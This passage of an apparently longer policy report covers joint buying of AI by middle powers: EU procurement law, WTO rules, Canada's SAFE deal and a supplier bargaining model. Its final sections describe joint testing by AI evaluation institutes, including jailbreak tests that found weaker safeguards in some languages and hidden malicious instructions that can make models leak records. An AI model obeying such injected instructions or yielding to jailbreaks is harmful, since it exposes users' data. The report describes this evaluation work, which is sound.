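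The assurance levels apply to cloud services. For AI systems, the Act relies more on non-price criteria called "Union added value". Agencies buying innovative cloud services or AI would have to give bidders some credit for using European hardware, software and research, and for strengthening Europe's security of supply. Because these criteria must be "ancillary and not decisive", an American bidder that scored nothing on them could still win with a better or cheaper product. Brookings calls the Act a small step in the right direction but doubts that, as drafted, it would change many purchasing decisions.

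The Act's closest equivalent to a purchase pledge is an objective that member states award at least 25% of their cloud and AI procurement to innovative small and medium-sized companies. That would spread contracts more widely, but those companies could still run their products on Amazon's servers.

The Act also provides for joint purchasing. If at least two member states signed an agreement, the Commission could negotiate contracts on behalf of their agencies, or buy services wholesale and resell them. A steering committee could admit agencies from candidate countries and from the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) without a separate treaty. The UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan belong to neither group. Adding them would take only a short amendment and may be the quickest route to joint purchasing among middle powers.

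None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have an equal say in the decision, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) summary. Members of the Parliament set out their position in November, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported. The Act was still in progress on 18 November, when the European Parliamentary Research Service last updated its briefing, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Most of the rules would apply only a year after the law entered into force.

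According to the briefing, several European organisations support the proposal, while critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Some European critics, including Warso and Irion (2026) in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, argue instead that it will more probably preserve the status quo than help a European alternative to grow. Warso and Irion say the Commission describes dependence as a sovereignty problem but addresses it with information-security tools. The Commission gives this worry some support when it concedes that earlier data-protection law pushed public bodies towards stricter contracts but "produced compliance solutions rather than concrete changes".

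### Model clauses and national guidance

Most other existing texts are softer. The EU's voluntary model contractual clauses for AI, which a Commission-backed group of public buyers updated in March 2025, turn duties from the EU's AI Act into wording that an agency can attach to a contract. They cover risk management, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and security. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. Both leave liability and the choice of governing law to the rest of the contract, so they do little to limit a foreign state's reach.

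The UK's 2020 guidelines for AI procurement advise officials to avoid lock-in to one vendor. Japan's Digital Agency issued guidance on generative AI in May 2025, with checklists for tenders and contracts and a channel for ministries to report problems. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, directs public bodies that use AI for high-impact purposes to give priority to products with a certificate or an impact assessment. Taiwan's 2023 guidelines forbid officials from putting confidential information into generative AI, except in closed systems that an agency runs on its own premises.

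| Term | Where governments already have something similar | What a shared standard would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Portability | EU Data Act; UK guidelines | The buyer's instructions, training examples and test results |
| Notice and continuity | Proposed EU Act, which makes agencies weigh the risk of disruption | A fallback that agencies rehearse |
| Running the model locally | Taiwanese guidelines, for confidential work | A right to a copy of a closed model |
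| Independent test evidence | South Korean preference for certified products; documentation under the EU model clauses | Acceptance of other members' results |
| Incident reporting | Japanese reporting channel | Notice from the supplier to all members at once |
| Legal jurisdiction | Proposed EU Act; French SecNumCloud | Trusted status for companies from other member countries |

The overlap is mainly in how officials should manage risk inside their own agencies. The terms that would have mattered most in June, continuity and a local copy, are the least developed. The rules on jurisdiction are the most detailed, but they create a problem for a coalition because EU law treats Japan and Canada as third countries, like the United States. The European Commission promises market access to companies from partner countries that meet the required assurance levels, but it is doubtful that a Japanese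 supplier could ever reach the highest level if that level excludes all foreign interference.

### Why five governments can get what one cannot

A supplier that considers only this one decision will meet a demand if the profit it would lose by refusing exceeds the cost of complying. That profit is the buyers' spending multiplied by the supplier's margin. Adding buyers increases it, while much of the cost stays the same because the supplier has to do the engineering only once.

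In a hypothetical example, five governments each spend €100 million a year with the same American developer on four-year contracts, and the developer keeps 30% as margin. Each contract therefore earns the developer €120 million over its life. The governments want a version of the developer's model that they can run in their own data centres, which would cost the developer €400 million to prepare and secure.

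| Governments making the demand | Margin at stake | Cost of compliance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €120 million | €400 million | Refuses |
| 3 | €360 million | €400 million | Refuses |
| 4 | €480 million | €400 million | Complies |
| 5 | €600 million | €400 million | Complies |

The coalition can still succeed if it loses one member, but not if it loses two. It could also offer to pay for the work. Splitting the €400 million among five governments would add 20% to their bills, while a government paying alone would have to pay double.

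The calculation assumes that the five governments want the same thing. If each demanded its own version, and each version cost €400 million, the developer would refuse them all because each government is worth only €120 million to it. This is the main argument for agreeing on common wording even if the governments never buy anything together.

It also assumes that the governments would really leave. The developer risks its margin only if refusing would lose it the contract, and many agencies have no alternative ready. Dutch auditors found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google supplied more than half of the 1,588 cloud services they examined, according to the European Commission, and some public tenders in Europe specify one company's services by name. A supplier that knows this will take the threat less seriously. Spending on alternatives therefore gives governments more bargaining power even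 if they stay with the American supplier.

Compliance can also have a less visible cost, which is lost profit from other customers. Suppose that granting portability to five governments obliged the developer to offer it to everyone, and that it lost €250 million in margin as other customers left. Compliance would then cost €650 million in total, and the developer would refuse even the full coalition. Terms that make it easier to switch suppliers are costly because a supplier's profits depend partly on customers finding it hard to leave. Incident reports don't make switching easier, so a coalition should find them easier to obtain.

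The United States uses the same method on its own suppliers. Cloud companies need authorisation under a common scheme, FedRAMP, to sell to federal agencies, and Germany's SAP has obtained it for three products. A foreign company will adapt to a buyer's standard if the buyer is big enough, but the US federal government buys far more technology than most middle powers do.

### How much of €2 trillion is leverage?

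EU public authorities spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, about 13.6% of the EU's economic output. Social Europe's *Europe’s €2 Trillion Lever* (2026) argues that this money could curb the power of the big technology companies, and Brookings contrasts it with the €10 billion of public money for Europe's planned AI computing centres. But most of the €2 trillion has nothing to do with AI, and governments cannot put pressure on Microsoft by withholding contracts for things it doesn't sell, such as construction work.

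The best available evidence on cloud and AI computing's share of public procurement comes from the EU's tender portal. In 2024, this category accounted for 0.34% of all award notices and about 3.13% of those for information and communication technology, according to the European Commission. These figures imply that information and communication technology as a whole made up about 11% of notices.

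These percentages count contracts, not euros. If cloud and AI computing contracts were of average size, they would be worth €6.8 billion a year, or 0.34% of €2 trillion. The true amount could be well above or below that. A single notice may cover a large framework deal, and many smaller purchases never appear on the portal. The count also leaves out AI software that agencies buy as ordinary applications or as part of a larger system. Still, spending would have to be about 15 times the estimate to reach €100 billion, or 5% of the €2 trillion.

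About €6.8 billion would matter to any supplier, but it equals only about 1% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest in 2026. Europe's whole cloud market was worth about €70 billion in 2022 and has grown quickly since, so public agencies probably account for less than a tenth of it. The agencies would have more leverage if private companies followed the same standard. Under the proposed EU Act, private operators of critical services could make similar risk assessments, and the Commission could later require some of them to do so. The European telecoms companies' association welcomed the direction of the Parliament's draft report but urged caution about extending mandatory requirements to private operators, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans*.

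The same money matters much more to a small supplier. If agencies moved a tenth of the estimated €6.8 billion to European providers, those providers would gain €680 million in revenue, almost twice OVHcloud's capital spending of €361 million in its 2025 financial year. The Central Intelligence Agency gave Amazon a $600 million contract in 2013, and the European Commission credits early public contracts of this kind with giving American cloud providers the steady income to expand. Public purchasing is probably better at helping new suppliers grow than at winning concessions from established ones.

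### Two proposals

In a RUSI guest commentary, Broderick McDonald, Connor Attridge and Alexandra MacEachern propose a UK-Canada partnership to speed up the use of AI in both countries' economies and armed forces. One of the partnership's five parts is shared procurement, standards and verification. They expect this to bring more bargaining power, lower prices and systems that work together, and to create a market large enough to keep founders from leaving for San Francisco or Shenzhen. The two governments would begin alone and later admit allies in Europe and Asia.

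The proposal does not specify contract terms or amounts, so its claim about bargaining power is hard to assess. Two medium-sized buyers may well spend too little to make a supplier change its product. The case for common verification is stronger because it does not depend on the buyers' size. If Canada accepted a British certificate, a small Canadian company could sell in both countries after one round of checks, whatever the American companies decided to do. Starting with two countries also makes it easier to agree on wording that others can later adopt.

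Brookings proposes that governments promise much more. Members would commit a defined share of their purchases, in named categories and over a fixed period, starting with critical infrastructure, telecommunications, defence and robotics. They would let one another's suppliers bid for these contracts. Companies could raise money against the promised contracts and use operating data from early use in hospitals or power grids to improve their products. Because governments have already budgeted for these services, the plan would not need new EU taxes or joint borrowing. It would still have to comply with trade and procurement laws, which limit discrimination against foreign suppliers.

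The plan covers more than the cloud budget, which is estimated at €6.8 billion. Committing a tenth of that budget would yield €680 million a year, while Brookings thinks a credible industrial AI programme needs several hundred billion dollars over several years. Rail networks, hospitals and armed forces buy far more than cloud services, and a pledge of 1% of all EU public purchasing would be worth €20 billion a year. The choice of categories is therefore sensible, but the plan's success depends heavily on which products qualify. Under a loose definition, a government could meet its target by counting an ordinary railway signalling contract that includes a little European software, while a strict one might leave agencies with nothing suitable to buy.

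Redirected money may also buy less. If a qualifying product cost 20% more than its rival, a pledge of €20 billion a year would buy hospitals and railways about €3.3 billion less equipment. Brookings' focus on critical systems may limit this loss. A government that accepts the argument should still state the premium it is willing to pay, since suppliers with guaranteed customers have less reason to keep their prices down.

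## Whether the law allows it and whether suppliers would comply

A government that pledges to buy from trusted suppliers may be breaking a treaty. All six middle powers have promised not to discriminate against American companies in much of their public purchasing, which limits the terms they can safely demand. American companies might also refuse the lawful terms, or meet them by writing new documents without changing the product.

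### The Agreement on Government Procurement

The treaty is the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA). WTO members can choose whether to join, and only about twenty parties have, counting the EU as one. The US trade representative's page *WTO Government Procurement Agreement* lists the United States, the EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Taiwan among them. China is still negotiating its entry.

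Taiwan takes part as Chinese Taipei. The agreement counts any "separate customs territory" as a country, so the other parties can take on obligations to Taiwan without recognising it as a state. A coalition that wants Taiwan as a member but fears a dispute with China could use this precedent.

Under the WTO's *Revised Agreement on Government Procurement* (2012), a government must treat another party's suppliers at least as well as its own, and at least as well as those of any other party. The second duty makes it hard for a coalition to favour its members' suppliers. If Canada opened a tender to British and Japanese companies but closed it to American ones, it would breach the agreement even though no Canadian company gained. A government also may not treat a locally established company worse because foreigners own it, which protects Amazon's German subsidiary. The agreement also bans "offsets",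 which are conditions that encourage local development, such as domestic content, investment or the licensing of technology.

These duties apply only to purchases that a party has agreed to cover. Each party lists the covered agencies, goods and services in annexes and sets a minimum contract value, about €140,000 for most central governments. Whether a subscription to a hosted AI model counts as a listed service depends on the wording of each annex, and negotiators wrote most of the annexes before such products existed.

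The agreement does not cover grants, loans or equity investments, or purchases made under the special procedures of an international agreement for a joint project. A coalition could therefore buy shares in Mistral or Cohere without offering OpenAI the same money, and governments that built a computing centre together under a treaty could write their own buying rules for it. These exceptions do not cover a ministry's ordinary subscription to a model, and the ministry may not split the contract to stay below the threshold.

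The security exception lets a government take any action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only when it is buying arms or something indispensable for national security or defence. An army or an intelligence agency could probably exclude American models on this ground, but a tax office would struggle to. A separate clause allows measures necessary to protect public order or safety, provided they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would require member states to identify services that matter for public order, fits this clause better than the security exception.

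The suspension of Fable 5 helps a government that relies on the public-order clause, because it can now point to a real interruption. The United States could reply that a rehearsed backup would deal with the danger without excluding anyone. For most civilian services, that reply seems right.

### Applying the rules to a tender

Suppose Germany's health ministry plans to spend €40 million over four years on an AI system to summarise patient records. The bidders are the German subsidiary of an American cloud company, a Canadian developer and a South Korean one. If the GPA covers the contract, some requirements the ministry could set would carry much more legal risk than others.

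| Requirement | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry can take its instructions, training examples and test results to another supplier | Probably lawful | Any bidder can comply |
| The bidder supplies independent test evidence | Probably lawful | Foreign bidders can comply if the ministry accepts equivalent tests from abroad |
| The system keeps working for 90 days after an outside order to stop it | Arguable | It describes a function, but American bidders may be unable to promise it |
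| No government outside the EU can compel access to the data | Arguable | It probably needs the public-order exception |
| Bidders earn extra points for European chips or investment in Germany | Open to challenge | It looks like an offset |
| The bidder's owners come from the EU, Canada or Japan | Open to challenge | It discriminates by nationality |

The GPA tells agencies to specify, where appropriate, what a product must do rather than how it should be designed. It also forbids specifications and testing procedures that create unnecessary obstacles to trade. A coalition should therefore require that the service survive an interruption, rather than exclude American suppliers by name. An American bidder might meet that requirement by placing a copy of its model with a German host, if US export law allowed it. But if no American company could comply, Washington could call the clause a disguised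 nationality test, so the terms that best protect buyers against the US government are also the hardest to defend.

A losing bidder would probably go first to a German review body, since the GPA obliges every party to give suppliers a way to challenge awards. Washington could also bring a case at the WTO. If Germany lost and appealed, the dispute could remain unresolved, because the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to function since December 2019 as a result of the United States blocking new judges. American retaliation outside the WTO is a more serious worry than a lost case.

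### Bidders from outside the EU

Under EU law, companies from countries that have no procurement agreement with the EU cannot claim equal treatment when bidding for public contracts, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-652/22* (2024). An agency may still let them bid, case by case, but they cannot use EU procurement law to contest the result. The ruling came after Kolin, a Turkish construction company, challenged the award of a Croatian railway contract to a competitor.

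Companies from GPA countries keep their right to equal treatment, so the ruling makes it easier to reject a Chinese bidder but not an American one. Sanchez-Graells (2024) criticised the ruling in *The Court of Justice decidedly jumps on the procurement protectionism bandwagon* as a protectionist turn that came close to a complete ban and created legal uncertainty.

In the same judgment, the court held that only the EU, and not its member states, can make general rules on outside companies' access to public tenders. France could agree common contract clauses with Canada, but it could not promise Canadian companies a general right to bid for French contracts. A reciprocal-access agreement has to be made with the EU, which makes it slower to negotiate but much broader in scope.

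In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a Public Procurement Act that would replace three directives with one regulation and give more room to favour European suppliers. EUbusiness' *New Europe-focused EU public procurement rules could save EUR 650m* (2026) reports that quality criteria would normally count for at least 30% of an award, and that agencies could include security, resilience and a preference for European products among them. The Commission could also restrict a foreign country's coverage if that country denied European companies fair access or if the EU needed to avoid a dependence that threatened its supplies. Stéphane Séjourné, the commissioner who presented the plan, said European money should create jobs in Europe rather than "filling the order books of our competitors".

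The proposed power to address dependence could in principle apply to American cloud services, but an EU law would not cancel the EU's obligations under the GPA. To withdraw coverage lawfully, the EU would have to notify the other GPA parties, which could then withdraw a similar amount of access for European companies. The proposal also still needs approval from the European Parliament and member states (Tao and Ma, 2026, *EU's procurement act reportedly targets China*).

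The Industrial Accelerator Act, which the Commission proposed in March 2026, shows how a preference could include partner countries. It would favour goods made in Europe but admit "trusted partners", including countries with EU trade deals and GPA members, depending on how open their own markets were (Pandiello, 2026, *Reciprocity to determine non-EU access to bloc’s industrial support, official says*). The Act covers steel, cement, aluminium, cars and clean technology (Djaghe, *EU plans adoption of Made in EU procurement preferences*), so it would not help a Canadian AI company. A similar law for AI would also admit American companies unless the Commission found the US market closed to European ones.

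### How Canada joined SAFE

Canada has gone furthest in getting its companies into a protected European market. Security Action for Europe (SAFE) is a €150 billion EU loan programme that member states use to buy defence equipment. Canada and the EU signed a security and defence partnership in June 2025 and an agreement on SAFE in February 2026. According to the European Parliament's *EU–Canada Agreement*, Parliament approved the SAFE agreement by 466 votes to 169. The Brussels Times' *EU's SAFE defence funding expands beyond Europe in landmark deal with Canada* reported that the Council completed the process in June.

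The agreement between the European Union and Canada (2026) is worth studying as a draft for an AI coalition, because it replaces a simple test of nationality with conditions on ownership, parts and control:

- A Canadian company must have its executive management in Canada or Europe. If someone from another country controls it, it can take part only with a guarantee that the owner will not restrict deliveries or see classified information, and at least one member state has to verify that guarantee.
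- At least 20% of the cost of a product's components must come from the EU, Ukraine or certain neighbouring countries. Components from other countries, including the United States, may make up no more than 35%.
- For the more sensitive products, the contractor must be able to change the design without another country's permission and to replace parts that are under foreign restrictions.
- Canada must give European buyers access on terms no worse than those for its own agencies, even in a shortage.

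The last condition is close to what foreign users of Fable 5 lacked. It binds the supplier's government as well as the supplier, which an ordinary contract with a company cannot do. The condition on components would be much harder to meet in AI. American-designed processors account for so much of the cost of a data centre that a European or Canadian AI service running on Nvidia hardware could easily exceed the 35% limit.

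To take part in SAFE, Canada owes €2.5 million towards administration and 15% of the value of the Canadian content in its companies' contracts. An initial instalment of €7.5 million equals the charge on €50 million of content. The first Canadian winner was Marconi, a Montreal company that will supply the Polish army with radios worth more than C$10 million, according to Narcity's *First Canadian firm awarded contract under SAFE agreement, Carney says*. That is a small return so far on a €150 billion programme, though deliveries under the contract run until 2030. Britain's talks on joining SAFE broke down in November 2025 over the size of its contribution.

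Governments can defend SAFE's preferences under the GPA's security exception because they apply to military purchasing, but the same conditions in a civilian AI tender, such as one for hospital software, would invite a challenge from the United States.

Outside defence, Canadian companies already have access to many EU tenders through the GPA and CETA, the trade agreement between Canada and the EU. Yet in 2025 both sides were preparing new preferences for their own suppliers. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint report* (2025) records that, at a meeting that December, Canadian officials described their "Buy Canadian" policy and EU officials described planned preferences for European products. In October 2026 the two sides launched an alliance based on reciprocity in agreed industrial sectors. In *Canada and the European Union Building Together an Alliance for the Future* (2026), the EU and Canada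 promise joint work on "trusted and sovereign cloud and compute infrastructure". Exempting each other's suppliers from the new preferences would give that promise some commercial value.

### American trade threats

The US government has responded to foreign digital rules with threats that go far beyond legal complaints. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. In August Trump threatened countries that had digital taxes or digital-market rules with higher tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports. This was a clearer attempt to dictate other countries' policy than the order against Fable 5, because Trump named the concession he wanted.

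In December 2025 the US trade representative's office named SAP, Spotify, Mistral and several other European firms as having enjoyed free access to the American market. It warned of fees or restrictions on foreign services if the EU continued what it called discrimination against American services. The disputes were mostly about taxes, fines and regulation. On procurement, the office has for years criticised France's SecNumCloud rules for hosting sensitive data in its annual reports on trade barriers.

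Tariffs make such threats expensive to ignore. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. One extra percentage point of tariff on those goods would cost about €5.3 billion a year if export volumes stayed the same, not far below the rough estimate of €6.8 billion for all EU public spending on cloud and AI computing. American importers would bear some of the cost, but a German finance minister might still reasonably ask whether a strict cloud clause was worth the risk to the car industry. The United States has also used trade talks to win purchases. In a joint statement in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

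A coalition would be safer if it began with terms that are easy to defend in public, such as requests for test evidence. These requests are hard to present as an attack on American companies if they also apply to the French company Mistral. Ownership rules would provoke more retaliation, and the countries most exposed to American tariffs or most dependent on American troops would be the first to want those rules dropped.

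### A new product, new paperwork or no sale

The hope that suppliers will change their products for everyone comes from the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules worldwide because one compliant version is cheaper than several. The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Once companies had rebuilt the systems that store data and record users' consent, they saved little by keeping a weaker version for other countries.

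Schwab and colleagues review a dispute over whether AI works the same way. Christoph (2026) argues that AI compliance is divisible, meaning a company can comply in one market without changing what it does elsewhere. It can sell the same model everywhere, giving European customers full risk assessments and other customers only the documents their local law requires. The extra documents cost little compared with training the model. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models because rules may eventually require changes to the model itself, but the exception applies only if regulators specify those changes early enough.

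Iradukunda (2025) replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already apply to the model itself. Customising a model for each market would be so expensive that the code becomes the worldwide baseline for companies that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused.

Iradukunda's argument is more convincing for work that a developer does once, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or protecting its weights from theft, than for safeguards that operate when someone uses the model. Anthropic sold one underlying model as two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with different safeguards and different customers, so it can vary safeguards without training a new model. A company could also vary them by country.

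Divisibility partly helps procurement. A coalition mainly wants protection for its own agencies, and a supplier will grant a term more readily if it does not have to offer it to everyone. However, the supplier may change only the paperwork. An agency needs to know that the system works after the supplier disconnects it, and a certificate that somebody ran a test or wrote a continuity plan does not establish that. Buyers can check this by requiring a live demonstration before they pay.

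AI companies have sometimes withheld products from regulated markets. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after an order from the data-protection authority. The service returned with clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. In 2024 Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, citing competition rules, but brought them to European iPhones the following spring. Meta has been less accommodating. It complained of unpredictable European regulation in 2024, and its licences for later Llama models that handle images excluded companies and individuals based in the EU.

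These were consumer or open-weight products under laws that covered a whole market, and the companies had an interest in blaming the regulator for the delay. Refusing a procurement clause is easier, because a supplier can decline to bid for one contract and still sell to everyone else in the country. An excessive demand would probably leave the agency with no good bids, which would entitle it to an exemption under the proposed EU cloud law.

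Large suppliers will still make expensive changes for a large enough market. In January 2026, Amazon opened a separate European Sovereign Cloud in Germany, which it owns but staff in the EU run. It plans to invest €7.8 billion in it. Such companies seem willing to move data, staff and even legal entities to win European customers, but they will not give up control, the only change that would put a service fully beyond the reach of American law.

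### What it costs to exclude the best seller

Bid preferences usually raise prices, partly because they discourage competitive companies from bidding. Marion (2007), in *Are Bid Preferences Benign?*, compared Californian road contracts that gave small businesses a 5% advantage with similar contracts that did not. The state paid 3.8% more under the preference, mainly because fewer large, low-cost companies bid. The same mechanism would apply in any market with a few efficient sellers, although road building is very different from AI.

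The best-known domestic preference is the US Buy American Act of 1933. *The Increasing Cost of Buying American* (Bombardini, Gonzalez-Lira et al., 2024) estimated that the Act had created up to 100,000 manufacturing jobs at a cost of $111,500 to $137,700 each. Recent rules that require more domestic components would cost even more per job, because manufacturers have to give up cheaper foreign parts. A European rule on chips would make this problem worse, because Europe has no equivalent of Nvidia's processors.

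A mild preference for domestic bidders can occasionally save money. *Government Procurement and International Trade* (McAfee and McMillan, 1989) showed that favouring weaker domestic bidders may push a strong foreign bidder to lower its price. If Microsoft knows that a European rival has a 10% price preference, it has a reason to bid lower. Excluding Microsoft removes that pressure and leaves the European bidder with less competition. A price preference of a stated size is therefore better than exclusion for most civilian purchases, although the GPA restricts both when the losing company is American.

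A government may lose more money by buying a weaker AI model than by paying a higher price. Suppose an agency pays €300 a year per employee for a model that saves three hours of work a week, and a preferred alternative at the same price saves two and a half. Over 45 working weeks, at €40 an hour, the difference is €900 per employee, or three times the licence fee. The loss would be much smaller in routine work that both models do well, and larger in cyber defence, where a missed vulnerability can shut down a hospital. An agency can measure the difference before it commits by running both models on a sample of its own work.

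## Joint safety testing: what the evaluation institutes have done together

Independent test evidence is one of the easier terms for a coalition of buyers to demand, but someone has to produce it. An agency may be able to test models on its own paperwork, but it will usually struggle to find out whether a model helps with cyberattacks, or whether it leaks a patient's records after reading a malicious instruction hidden in a file. Several governments have created public institutes to answer such questions, and ten of these institutes now belong to a common network.

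### What an evaluation institute does

An evaluation institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models. Its staff give a model a set of tasks, record what it does and score the results. Capability tests measure whether the model can do things such as break into a computer. Safeguard tests measure whether it refuses harmful requests and how easily a jailbreak bypasses those refusals. Newer tests cover agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps.

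Scoring is simple when a question has one right answer. Otherwise, either people or a second AI model, known as a judge, must read and score the responses. An AI judge can score thousands of responses cheaply, and the institutes have devoted much of their joint work to finding out how far to trust one.

To run a test, an institute needs tasks, software, computing power and access to the model. The software is the easiest to get. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes an open-source package called Inspect, and Singapore's institute uses another called Moonshot.

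### Four kinds of cooperation

Institutes can share methods, run one test together, divide the tests among themselves, or agree to recognise one another's results.

When institutes share methods, they exchange tasks, software and scoring guides, but each still runs its own tests. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts information by how risky it would be for the British and American institutes to share it with the others. Thurnherr considers evaluation standards and software safe to share, but thinks detailed methods for drawing out dangerous abilities need more care because a leak could help an attacker. Thurnherr would not share test results for unreleased models by default, since developers might stop cooperating with an institute that revealed their secrets.

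When institutes run a test together, they put the same questions to the same model and compare scores. This exposes mistakes that a single team would miss, but it saves no work.

Dividing the tests saves work. If four institutes each want to check a new model for hacking, biological, fraud and privacy risks, they will run 16 tests if they work separately but only four if they share them out. But no institute then repeats another's test, so nobody finds the errors in it. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture" for a similar reason. Running each test at two institutes would take eight tests, half the original number, and still provide a check on every result.

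Mutual recognition of test results, which some product-safety regulators already practise, is the most demanding arrangement. Governments have to agree in advance what score is good enough, which version of a model a result covers, and what happens when one of them doubts another's work. A partnership between the US institute and Scale AI, an American company that tests models, was a small step in this direction. It let developers test a model once and choose whether to share the results with institutes in other countries, although sharing a result does not oblige a foreign government to accept it.

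### From San Francisco to San Diego

The institutes' network builds on a statement of intent from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It first met in San Francisco that November, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Taiwan is not a member. Thurnherr notes that the founding members committed to sharing research, test results and technical tools "as appropriate", which left each free to decide what to share.

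During 2025 the British and American institutes both dropped the word "safety" from their names. At a meeting in Canada, members also discussed renaming the Network, but some opposed it, according to Yoo (2025) in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*. The members agreed to keep working together even though their governments' approaches were diverging.

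In December, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British government announced the new name and the UK's role as coordinator in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025).

The Network has a British coordinator, but it is not a coalition of middle powers. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), founded it and remains a member. CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, adds that the members' early consensus reflects much of CAISI's work. For a government worried about dependence,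 American influence over testing methods matters less than American control over models, because anyone can keep using a method NIST has published, whatever the US government later decides.

### What the members agreed and what they left open

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement from the San Diego discussions. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it. They should publish enough detail for others to repeat it, check the records for faults, state how uncertain the results are and consider different languages and cultures. They should also describe each test separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. These points are uncontroversial among researchers, but a procurement officer could turn most of them into a checklist for the test reports that bidders submit.

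Members and companies could not settle five questions. One was whether every test needs a "risk model", an account of how the measured trait could lead to real harm. Others were what to test first when money is short and how much to publish when the details could help an attacker. The participants thought report templates were useful but disagreed on how flexible they should be. Without a common format, it is hard for one government to read another's results, let alone rely on them.

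They also lacked a settled way to test AI systems as opposed to models. Agencies buy systems, which include the model and the filters, data and tools around it. A test of the model beneath Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, would not have covered the safeguards that set the two products apart.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It is for third-party evaluators who run existing tests that software can score, and it covers choosing a test, designing the procedure, getting a fair performance out of the model and finding faults. Under the guidance, evaluators should always score different models by the same criteria, but they may vary the prompts to find each model's best performance. They should also compare an AI judge's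 scores with human ones on a representative sample.

The document does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, or studies of how much a model helps a person cause harm. It also does not explain how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow it exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether a hospital should use the model. Mutual recognition would need an agreement on how to interpret results.

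Three Network members have published their own answers to some of the open questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. Canada's argued for openness about methods, except for material such as chemical and biological test sets or new jailbreaks. France's advised evaluators with few resources to start with light tests and to ask which decision the result will inform. These are the institutes' individual views, not joint positions. The Network plans further guidance, particularly on agents.

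### One test, three scores

The Network's first joint exercise was a pilot in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used public tests that were already too easy for leading models because they wanted to study the testing process.

On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore at first scored the model at 89.9%, the UK at 94.8% and the United States at 96.4%. The teams compared their code and found that they had extracted answers from the model's output differently and set different limits on its length. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. In a tender requiring 90%, the model would have failed on Singapore's first score and passed on the other two.

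On a reading test, the British and American teams got different scores for the same model because they prompted it differently, not because either made a mistake. The British team gave it basic instructions and recorded 73.3, while the American team spent time improving its prompts and recorded 82.7. The British score is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score is closer to what a skilled user could get. A buyer who accepts foreign results has to know which of these a test measured.

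### The multilingual exercise

For the next exercise, presented in Paris in February 2025, Network members translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the main tests, and institutes with fluent speakers reviewed the answers. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that reviewers found an average of 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, where only about 50% of at least one model's responses were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

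The AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. It often wrongly accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In response to a prompt about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, for example, one model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what the sample needed. The judge accepted this answer, though the human reviewer did not.

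Differences in local law also complicated the scoring. Canada's team, which reviewed the Cantonese answers, found that one prompt meant to test respect for copyright involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. The same prompt would still be a fair test in the UK, where copyright lasts 70 years after an author's death. A mutual recognition agreement would have to allow for such differences.

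The UK also led a cybersecurity strand, in which it tested Mistral Large on a public set of hacking tasks and a French set, with about 130,800 attempts in total. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) cautions against taking any of the exercise's results as a sign that a system is unsafe or fit for release.

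### Testing agents in nine languages

The third exercise, in July 2025, is the largest so far. It is also the most relevant to middle powers, because the United States did not take part. The nine participants were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on both strands.

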